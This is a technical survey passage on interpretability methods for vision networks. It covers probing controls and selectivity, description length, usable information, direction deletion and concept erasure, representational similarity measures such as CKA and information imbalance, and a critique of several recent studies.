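| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

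On layer 1, the linear probe is slightly less accurate than the nonlinear one but far more selective. The nonlinear probe's 0.1-point advantage in accuracy may therefore reflect its greater ability to memorise. Layer 1 gives higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer 1 probe relies on word identity, which is easier to read close to the input. Layer 2 would look hardly better than an untrained network if judged on accuracy alone.

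They also looked for ways to make nonlinear probes more selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Smaller training sets and a penalty on large weights also raised selectivity at some settings. Dropout, which switches off random values during training and was the most popular safeguard at the time, did not help consistently.

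Control tasks are hard to transfer to images because they assign random labels to items that recur, as words do. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers*, notes a similar difficulty with properties of whole sentences. In images, object categories could serve as the recurring items. A control for the probe of an object's usual colour would assign each kind of object a random colour and test whether the probe learns the assignment. Chen and colleagues addressed the risk of memorisation by testing the probe on kinds of object absent from its training data, where memorised colours would not help.

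A probe's accuracy may also come from patch position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, used two controls for position. One gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves whatever position alone can predict. For a probe that estimates distance from the camera, the second control would shuffle the distances of all bottom-left patches among the photographs, and do the same for every other position. Bottom-row patches would still be labelled as near on average, because they often show the floor, so the control would measure how well a probe can predict distance from position alone.

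Distance is a number, so accuracy does not apply. For such cases *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geography, used the proportion of the control's error that the real probe removes:

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

The value is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than the control.

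High accuracy on a control task can come from the layer as well as from the probe, which is a serious objection to treating selectivity as a property of the probe. Treating it that way assumes that activations contain nothing useful for a random task, but a layer that represents word identity well contains the information needed to predict random word labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on such labels, which would have made it the least selective method in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. The same problem would arise with a vision layer that represents patch position well.

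### Description length

Another approach measures how much effort a probe needed to reach its accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagined a sender who has the activations and labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible, and the message can be short if a simple rule connects activations to labels.

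The easier of their two methods is the *online code*. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its probabilities to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ categories and $t_i$ labels sent after step $i$, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

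where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a label to which it gives 90% costs 0.15 bits. A property that the probe picks up from a few examples is therefore cheap, while a random assignment stays expensive until the probe has memorised it.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech comparison with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real labels and 91.9% for random ones, but the code for the real labels took 96 kilobits and the code for the random ones took 515. On the input layer, below layer 1, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), because each word's vector was the same in every sentence and fully determined its random label. The real labels still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against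 302.

Their other method, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[L_{\text{labels}}(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights fixed in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, which grows as training moves them away from $\alpha$. The second term is the average over $\beta$ of $L_{\text{labels}}(\theta)$, the number of bits needed to encode the labels when the probe has weights $\theta$. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that earlier work found that variational codes often give loose estimates and online codes much tighter ones. In Voita and Titov's experiment, however, the two methods agreed closely, and the variational codes were slightly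 shorter.

The layer with the best description length can depend on the number of labelled images, so description length alone does not determine which layer is best. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows this with two representations of a string of $d$ bits. The label is the parity of a fixed subset of the bits (whether it contains an odd number of ones). One representation is a noisy copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10% of the time, and the other is the string itself. A probe on the noisy copy reaches 90% accuracy at once and never improves. A suitable probe on the string learns little until it has seen about $d$ examples, after which it can solve for the subset and make no mistakes. The noisy copy therefore scores better on both accuracy and description length when the dataset is small, and the string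 scores better on both when it is large.

A late layer of a classifier may resemble the noisy copy, and an early layer the string. In that case a depth profile made with 1,000 images could peak in a different place from one made with a million. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and counting the examples needed to reach it:

$$\varepsilon\text{-sample complexity} = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}$$

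where $L(n)$ is the expected loss on new data after training on $n$ examples. If no layer reaches the target with the images available, the comparison has no winner, whereas accuracy would have named one.

### Usable information

The rise of probe accuracy with depth looked paradoxical because later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, removed the paradox by changing the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of probes an observer may use, for instance all linear ones. The usable information, or *$\mathcal{V}$-information*, that activations $Z$ carry about a label $Y$ is

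$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[z](y)\big]$$

The second term is the lowest cross-entropy that any permitted probe can achieve, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for probes that are not given the activations. In the XOR example, the best linear probe on the two inputs gives every label a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. A linear probe on the hidden layer can give every correct label a probability arbitrarily close to one, so the usable information is 1 bit. The ordinary mutual information with the label is 1 bit for both the inputs and the hidden layer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

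For linear regression with a fixed noise level, usable information reduces to $R^2$, the share of variance explained, multiplied by the total variance of the property. Usable information is also easy to estimate, since the held-out loss of an ordinary probe gives the second term. The gap between the estimate and the true value has an upper bound that typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ examples and grows with the richness of $\mathcal{V}$. Xu and colleagues included one image experiment, which recovered the order of frames in videos of moving digits but did not compare layers.

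A conditional version helps with correlated properties. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses it to measure what an input adds once some other attribute $C$ is already known:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z, C)$$

Suppose $Y$ is an object's usual colour and $C$ is its category. The category determines the usual colour (bananas are yellow), so the conditional information is zero at every layer, however accurate the probe. If $Y is instead the object's colour in the photograph, the conditional information can be well above zero, because objects of the same category can differ in colour, as red and green apples do. A probe for the photographed colour that adds nothing beyond category is probably only detecting the object's category. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the conditional measure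 to whole representations instead of single labels.

### Matching width and sample size

None of these measures makes layers of different widths comparable. A linear yes-or-no probe can fit any labelling of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions if $N \le d + 1$ and the points have no special alignment. With 3,000 training images, a probe on the 4,096 values of a feedforward activation can fit random labels perfectly, while a probe on a residual stream of 1,024 values almost never can. Held-out images reveal the overfitting, but the wide layer still needs stronger regularisation, so using a single setting for all layers will favour some of them.

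A fair comparison of layers would use the same images for each layer, reduce every layer to the same number of dimensions with a projection fitted on the training images, tune the regularisation separately for each layer on validation images, and repeat everything with several random samples. The projection can still affect the comparison because it discards more from wider layers. Reporting results for two or three numbers of dimensions shows whether the ranking of the layers depends on that number.

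### What training adds and removes

A random-weight control applies the probe to a network with random weights, rather than changing the labels as a control task does. Hermann and Lampinen used this control in 2020 to test whether a network becomes sensitive to a feature by strengthening that feature or by weakening the others.

In one study, the main images each showed one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. The features were combined independently, so shape did not predict colour. The test images also contained values of the other features that had not appeared in training. For example, a colour classifier might have to name the colour of triangles after seeing only other shapes. This design removes correlations between the features, which is rarely possible with photographs.

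In untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to decode from the upper layers, followed by shape and then texture. On images of large letters made of small ones, a probe of untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letters with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training strengthened the feature that the network had to classify, unless a probe could already read it perfectly. It also partly suppressed the other features, such as colour in networks trained on shape.

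Training also suppressed features that would have been useful. When shape and colour both predicted the correct answer perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, but shape was less decodable than before training in two of its upper layers. When shape and texture were redundant, training favoured shape. In each case, it favoured the feature that was easier to decode from the untrained network. In other experiments, one feature determined the answer and a second only correlated with it. Training suppressed the second feature by roughly the same amount at most correlation strengths, and strengthened it slightly only when the two matched 90% of the time.

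These results show why a depth profile should be compared with one from an untrained network. Without that comparison, high colour accuracy in a late layer looks learned, even though training may have reduced it. However, the evidence comes from convolutional networks and synthetic pictures, and colour, shape and texture are never independent in photographs of real objects.

*Shape or Texture* (2021) points out that predicting one shape label for a whole image cannot show whether a layer represents the outline, and instead trains a readout to recover shape pixel by pixel. A single-author 2026 preprint extends the random-weight control to every layer of a vision transformer.

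### Boundaries and depth in a vision transformer

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) probed the patch tokens of a ViT-Base model trained to classify images from the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 categories. One probe predicted whether a patch touches a boundary that most human annotators had drawn, using 200 training and 200 test photographs from BSDS500. The other predicted the patch's depth, meaning its average distance from the camera, using 675 training and 654 test photographs of indoor scenes from NYU Depth V2. Each probe had a linear version with 769 parameters and a nonlinear one with about 197,000. Layers are numbered from 0 (the patch embedding) to 12.

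The boundary scores below are average precision, which is higher when a probe ranks boundary patches above others. Ranking patches at random would give about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test images. The distance errors are in units of ten metres, so an error of 0.0875 is 87.5 centimetres.

| Layer | Boundaries, trained | Boundaries, random weights | Distance error, trained | Distance error, random weights | Distance error, trained, nonlinear probe |
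|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 | 0.1110 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.1076 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 | 0.0934 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 | 0.0920 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 | 0.0947 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 | 0.1261 |

Training clearly improves the boundary score at layers 5 and 6, where the trained network scores 0.23 higher than the random one, but this advantage has almost disappeared by layer 12. The random network's score also rises from 0.392 to about 0.60 within three blocks, so a good part of the early rise needs no training. Layer 0 may score low because it is a linear function of the pixels, and no weighted sum of pixels can respond both to a dark-to-light edge and to its reverse. Almost any nonlinear function, including a random one, would help with that. This explanation is simpler than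 Sanghavi's, which attributes the low score to missing context from other patches.

The gain for distance is smaller. Sanghavi reports a 23% reduction in error relative to a random-weight figure of about 0.107, but the trained network's error of 0.0875 is only 18% lower. Relative to the random network at the same layer, the reduction is 22% at layer 8, 9% at layer 12 and 6% at layer 0. Sanghavi suggests that distance can be partly predicted from the random network because lower patches in indoor photographs tend to be nearer. Training could also have made position easier to read, in which case some of the 22% reduction would come from position. Shuffling the distances among patches at the same position would test this.

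The preprint's central claim is that boundaries are decoded best at layers 5–6 and distance two to three layers later, at layer 8, an order Sanghavi compares to the progression from V1 to IT. But the distance error is the same at layers 5 and 8 to four decimal places, and 3 millimetres larger at layer 6. The preprint reports no repeated runs that could be used to distinguish such differences from noise. With the nonlinear probe, distance is decoded best at layer 6 and boundaries at layers 6–7, so distance no longer peaks after boundaries, although Sanghavi describes the offset as consistent across both kinds of probe.

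The layers where the curves rise, in the same results, are better evidence for an order. By layer 3, the boundary score has made 96% of its total improvement, while the linear distance probe has made only 20%. The distance probe then catches up in a single block, with an error of 0.0887 at layer 4. This is consistent with boundaries becoming linearly readable about one layer before distance. The claim is modest because the results come from one network, use different photographs for the two properties and include no measure of uncertainty.

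### Why deleting the probe's direction does not prove use

To test whether the signal matters, Sanghavi deleted it. If $\hat{w} = w/\|w\|$ is the direction of the probe's weights, the deletion removes that component from each activation vector:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Deleting one particular direction raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, while deleting a random direction reportedly changed it by less than 1%. Sanghavi concludes that a single direction holds nearly all of the distance signal.

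The first result follows from the definition of the probe. Its prediction is $w \cdot h + b$, and after the deletion

$$w \cdot h' + b = w \cdot h - (h \cdot \hat{w})(w \cdot \hat{w}) + b = w \cdot h - w \cdot h + b = b$$

After the deletion, the probe outputs the same value, $b$, for every patch of every photograph. The new error therefore measures how well that constant fits the distances, not where the network stores them. At layer 0 the error rises by 153%, from 0.1127 to 0.2850, although the trained network is barely more accurate than the random one there. At layer 6 it rises by only 49%, to 0.1305. The rise is smaller at layer 6 because the offset there is a better constant guess, so it does not support Sanghavi's interpretation that layer 6 spreads the signal over several directions. Since one constant achieves 0.1305 on these photographs, any larger error after deletion comes from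 a badly placed offset.

The two supporting tests have the same weakness. Gradually deleting the direction made the error grow smoothly, which Sanghavi cites as evidence against circularity. But with a share $\alpha$ deleted, the prediction is $(1-\alpha)\,w \cdot h + b$, so the average absolute error is a convex function of $\alpha$. For any well-fitted probe, this error starts close to its minimum and therefore has to rise smoothly. The random directions are a weak comparison because a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to $w$, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. Even so, the change was about 9% at layer 0 and nearly 2% at layer 6, rather than under 1%.

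Another experiment swapped the component along the probe's direction between two photographs and checked how the probes at later layers responded. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. Sanghavi infers that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer, because the effect would have stayed near 100% if the layers had only passed the signal along. That inference assumes all the probes read the same direction. If the next probe's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the first, it would register only half the effect even if the network left the swapped component unchanged.

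All of these experiments measure the output of a probe. According to the preprint's discussion, the random-direction control rules out circularity. But the preprint also lists as a limitation that deleting the direction shows only that it matters to the probe, and that a claim about the network would require measuring the network's classification scores.

### Erasing a property and measuring the output

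To show that a network uses a property, an experimenter must show that changing the property changes the network's output. One way to test this is *concept erasure*, in which the experimenter removes the property from a layer's activations, runs the remaining layers on the result and compares the network's predictions with the original ones.

Removing a property takes more than one deletion of a probe's direction, because a probe gives little weight to noisy directions and so misses some of the differences between the categories. Suppose two units respond to an apple's colour. Red apples average +1 on both and green apples −1 on both, but the noise has a variance of 1 on the first unit and 0.1 on the second. The best linear probe gives the second unit ten times the weight of the first and is right more than 99.9% of the time. Once its direction is deleted, this probe gives the same answer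 for every apple, but a new probe trained on what remains is still right 82% of the time.

Belinkov describes a procedure by Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) that handles this by repetition:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete its direction from all activations.
3. Repeat both steps, with a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats the baseline.
4. Run the rest of the network and measure its performance on its own task.

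Deleting many directions damages a network whatever they contain, so the effect should be compared with that of deleting the same number of random directions. Another approach removes less by directly enforcing the condition $\mathrm{Cov}(h', y) = 0$, under which the average activation is the same for every category and no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. In the apple example, deleting the direction in which both units increase equally meets this condition in one step. LEACE, a 2023 method by Nora Belrose and colleagues, computes such an erasure with a formula instead of repeated training. Sanghavi names it as a more thorough alternative to deleting one direction.

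Such interventions have had mixed results in language models. When Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech, performance did not necessarily fall much, even if probes had read the property accurately. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test whether verbs agree with their subjects, so the probe had found information the model used. Probe accuracy therefore does not reliably predict whether a model uses a property.

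Even after erasure hides a property from every linear probe, later layers may recover it because they are nonlinear. Xu and colleagues observed a similar failure on tables of personal data, where features trained to hide an attribute from one class of predictor still revealed it to others. An unchanged output after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the property. A changed output can also mislead, because erasing distance from a photograph's activations may remove correlated properties too, such as the presence of a floor.

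Vision researchers have more often measured use by changing the image or deleting units. Zhou and colleagues, for example, deleted units and measured the classifier's own accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen ran an unusually direct test that changed the input, although they used strings of bits instead of images. A small network could predict the label from an easy feature, which a linear layer can extract, or from a difficult one that requires an exclusive-or. The difficult feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on data in which the other no longer predicted the label. The network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature was correct only 80% of the time. The easy feature remained decodable even when it was useless for the task, while the difficult one was reliably decodable only when the network was using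 it. This suggests that a successful probe is weaker evidence of use when the property is easy to compute from the input, as most low-level visual features are.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compared what probes could read from trained image classifiers with how the classifiers labeled images. The images combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and ImageNet classifiers tend to label such images by texture. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, however, probes identified shape more accurately than texture, at 77.9% against 65.6%. In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling, probes identified texture more accurately, at 80.9% against 66.2% for shape. Shape accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers and across ResNet-50's final pooling step, so the late stages seem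 to discard much of the shape information before it can affect the output. Probe accuracy in AlexNet's convolutional layers would therefore have wrongly suggested that the network classifies these images by shape.

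## Comparing layers by image similarity

A probe needs labels, and its result depends on how the experimenter trains it. Researchers can also compare two layers without training a decoder, by checking whether both place the same images close together. If a red apple lies close to a tomato in an early layer and close to a green apple in a late one, the network has moved from grouping these images by colour to grouping them by category.

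### Three measures

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) came from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues published it in 2008. For $n$ images, it fills a table $D^X$ with the dissimilarity of every pair at layer $X$, for instance one minus the correlation between their activations. It then does the same at layer $Y$ and correlates the two tables:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

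The layers can differ in width, and one of them can be a brain area, because the tables always have the same size.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares tables of inner products instead. Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). If $X$ and $Y$ have one row of activations per image, then $K = XX^\top$, $L = YY^\top$ and

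$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

where $H$ subtracts the averages. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by one number leaves it unchanged, but stretching a single direction does not.

*Information imbalance* uses only the order of distances. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, define it for $N$ points as

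$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1 \big\rangle$$

It is computed by finding each image's nearest neighbour in $A$, ranking that neighbour by its distance from the image in $B$, and averaging the ranks. For example, layer $A$ might represent five photographs of apples by brightness and redness, while layer $B$ represents only their brightness. Apple Q is red and the others are green.

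| Apple | Position in $A$ | Position in $B$ | Nearest in $A$ | Its rank in $B$ | Nearest in $B$ | Its rank in $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | 0 | R | 2 | Q | 4 |
| Q | (2, 20) | 2 | P | 1 | P | 1 |
| R | (5, 0) | 5 | P | 2 | Q | 4 |
| S | (11, 0) | 11 | T | 1 | T | 1 |
| T | (14, 0) | 14 | S | 1 | S | 1 |

The average ranks are 1.4 and 2.2, so $\Delta(A \to B) = 0.56$ and $\Delta(B \to A) = 0.88$. Neighbours in $A$ predict neighbours in $B$ better than the reverse, because Q lands between P and R without redness. Unrelated layers would give an average rank of 2.5 and an imbalance of 1. Perfect agreement gives an imbalance of 0.4 with five points, and this approaches 0 as $N$ grows. RSA and CKA are symmetric, so they would give the same value in both directions.

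The imbalance compares neighbourhoods, not information in the strict sense. Every late layer is a function of the earlier ones, but the imbalance from early to late can still be high because a network can move close neighbours far apart. The measures can also give conflicting results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two representations can have all distances in the same order, and therefore the same neighbours, but still fail a CKA criterion because the distances themselves differ.

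### Transformers and convolutional networks

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, computed CKA between all pairs of layers in several ViTs and ResNets. The ResNets had distinct stages, with little similarity between low and high layers, whereas low and high layers in the ViTs were much more alike. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the ViT was less similar to every ResNet layer. Layers at the same relative depth in the two architectures therefore did not correspond to the same stage of processing.

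To find the source of the uniformity, Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, which therefore replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it. Layers before the block then had little similarity to layers after it, and performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. The similarity between early and late layers thus depends on the residual stream. CKA does not identify which visual features the similar layers share.

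### Image neighbourhoods in four models

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, looked at the neighbours themselves. They compared four models:

| Model | Parameters | Architecture | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 1,362 million | Transformer | Predict the next pixel |
| DINOv2 | 1,136 million | Transformer | Self-supervised distillation, without labels |
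| ConvNeXt | 350 million | Convolutional | Classify ImageNet |
| ViT | 304 million | Transformer | Classify ImageNet |

They first measured information imbalance on 10,000 images. Layers at similar relative depths generally predicted each other best, even across models. The exception was iGPT, whose layers were nearly interchangeable, with imbalances of at most 0.15 among them, and most resembled the early layers of the other networks. DINOv2's last layers were hard to predict. The imbalance from an early iGPT layer to DINOv2's layer 35 was 0.92, close to the value for unrelated spaces, whereas a late DINOv2 layer predicted every iGPT layer with an imbalance of 0.6 or less.

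To test for low-level organisation, Mahaut and Baroni measured three properties of 2,000 photographs: the proportion of pixels on edges, colour warmth (red against blue intensity) and texture (how much the changes in intensity vary across the image). For each property they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which gave nine groups. They counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it. If the images were placed at random, 15.2% of neighbours would share a group. This is more than one in nine because an image can belong to several groups.

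In the early layers of all four models, over 48% of neighbours shared a group. The share then fell considerably in ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high into the late layers of DINOv2 and iGPT. In iGPT, it rose to 51% in the middle layers before declining slightly. The individual properties did not all follow this combined pattern, however. iGPT relied heavily on colour and started with far fewer edge and texture matches than the other models. Those matches increased with depth but only barely overtook those of the two classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt, even though the classifiers' matches had declined. DINOv2 stayed within 5% of its initial level until the late layers.

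To measure semantic organisation, they used 50 images from ManyNames, a dataset in which several people have named the object in each photograph. They measured the overlap between each image's names and those of its neighbours as the number of shared names divided by the total. The overlap increased with depth in ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. In iGPT it was low throughout and peaked in the middle layers. The accuracy of linear probes on three other datasets also peaked about halfway through iGPT, so in later layers category became harder to decode as well as less visible among neighbours.

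The 48% share in early layers may not come from training. Mahaut and Baroni compare it with random placement, not with an untrained network or with neighbours computed from raw pixels, and either of these might also score well on colour warmth. A match in a late layer may not reflect low-level features either. Beaches tend to be blue and smooth, so a layer that groups beaches would also match on colour and texture.

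### The effect of the training objective

Mahaut and Baroni attribute the differences in late layers mainly to the training objectives. A classifier can ignore an image's warmth once it has found the category, but a model that predicts the next pixel needs nearby colours right up to its output. DINOv2 benefits from keeping both detail and category because its training partly rewards telling individual images apart.

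The explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The two models that keep their low-level neighbourhoods have over 1.1 billion parameters, and the two that lose them have at most 350 million. Mahaut and Baroni suggest size as a further reason in DINOv2's case, although they call it the largest model and their table lists iGPT as larger. They also computed information imbalance for several sizes of DINOv3 and found the same overall pattern, but did not report the test with the nine groups for these models. Running that test on ConvNeXt models of equal size, one trained on labels and one with DINOv3's objective, would better separate the effect of the objective from that of size.

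Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks partially suppress irrelevant features supports the same conclusion. Their networks differed only in the feature they had to classify, although the experiment measured how well features could be decoded, not which images were neighbours. Together, the two studies make it likely that classification training, and not depth alone, causes late layers to stop grouping images by low-level features.

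### Properties that leave the neighbourhoods but stay decodable

Comparing nearest neighbours cannot establish Mahaut and Baroni's claim that classifiers "discard" low-level information in their final layers. Every dimension contributes to the distance between two images, so information along a single direction may barely affect which images are neighbours, even though a linear probe could recover it.

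Suppose a layer has 51 values per image. The first is +1 for warm images and −1 for cool ones. The other 50 relate to the image's category and vary independently, each with a variance of 4. Two images of the same warmth have an average squared distance of 50 × 2 × 4 = 400, and a difference in warmth adds only $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$. Among 2,000 images, half of them warm, about 55% of an image's ten nearest neighbours would match it in warmth, against 50% by chance. Yet a probe that uses only the first value would classify warmth perfectly. If the network multiplied that value by 20, nearly all neighbours would match in warmth, but the probe's accuracy would stay the same. The multiplication would also not affect representational similarity as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines it, because both versions of the layer contain the same information about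 the input.

Trained networks show the same separation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned two independent yes-or-no labels, one a linear function of its input and the other highly nonlinear. It predicted both perfectly on held-out inputs. In the last hidden layer, the linear label accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%, even though the output layer read both linearly from there. By RSA, this network was very similar to networks trained on the linear label alone and very different from those trained on the nonlinear label alone. Networks trained only on the nonlinear label were not particularly similar to one another, partly because a function such as XOR can be computed in several ways that are not linear transformations of each other.

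*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity scores amount to the agreement between linear decoders on two representations, averaged over a wide distribution of possible targets. Colour warmth is only one of these targets, so a decoder can still read it even when it barely affects the score. The average can also hide a serious loss of decodable information. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Ding and colleagues removed low-variance components from a layer, probe accuracy fell significantly while CKA hardly changed.

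### When similarity scores mislead

A few images can determine the score for a whole dataset. Large ResNets often contain long runs of layers with almost identical CKA profiles, which researchers call *block structure*. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, explain it by writing CKA in terms of principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most:

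$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_X^i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $u_X^i$ lists the images' normalised positions on it. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance in both layers, the score is approximately $\langle u_X^1, u_Y^1\rangle^2$. In one training run of a 164-layer ResNet, the images with extreme positions on this component had blue backgrounds, and in another run they had white ones. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of images removed the block structure in all three runs that Nguyen and colleagues examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The similarity between these layers therefore came from the background colour of a minority of images.

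Davari and colleagues produced the opposite error by taking the last hidden layer of a small convolutional classifier and shifting the points of one category away from the others, without crossing the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell to almost zero, although a single linear classifier sorted both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the point for one image out of 10,000 far enough also made the score collapse. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower CKA too.

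High scores can be just as uninformative. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of three networks, one trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and one with random weights, even though their filters were drastically different. They also retrained a classifier to change its table of CKA scores between layers while preserving its outputs. Making all layers look alike lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.5%, and making them look as different as possible lowered it to 85.4%. Ordinary training does not optimise for such scores, so these results do not refute the contrast between ViTs and ResNets, but they do show that a similar-looking table is weak evidence of similar computation.

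Width and sample size cause a further problem, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse. For two unrelated layers of $d$ independent values each, the squared entries of the table of covariances between them add up to an expected $d^2/(n-1)$, not to zero. Dividing by each layer's similarity to itself, about $d + d^2/n$, gives a chance-level CKA of roughly

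$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 values per image, this chance score is about 0.51 for 1,000 images and 0.09 for 10,000. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, especially for deep networks, which have more pairs to search. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the images in one network many times and recomputing the score, including the search. An observed score counts only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, an apparent convergence of large vision and language models mostly disappeared from global measures such as CKA, but much of the agreement between nearest neighbours remained. The chance level for shared neighbours is only $k/(n-1)$ when each image has $k$ of them, regardless of layer width.

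A weakness of neighbourhood measures is that they depend more on which images the researcher chooses. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilised at 10,000 images, but a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. Mahaut and Baroni checked that 10,000 images were enough for their information imbalances, but their test of low-level groups used far fewer, drawn from the extremes and middles of a single set of 2,000.

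## Reading single units and sparse features from images

Similarity scores describe a whole layer. To find out what one unit responds to, researchers can run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, as Rafegas and colleagues did for VGG-M. These photographs usually share several properties, which makes it hard to tell which one the unit responds to. In InceptionV1, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, many of the photographs that most activate unit 379 of layer 3b show clocks. The unit could be responding to clocks, to round objects in general, or to any edge that curves in one direction.

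### Optimising an image

*Feature visualisation* replaces the search through photographs with an optimisation. It looks for the image $x$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_p(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $a_p(x)$ is the unit's activation at position $p$ of its map, $P$ is the set of positions, and $R$ is a penalty, or *regulariser*, with strength $\lambda$. The optimisation starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that increases this expression, while the network's weights stay fixed.

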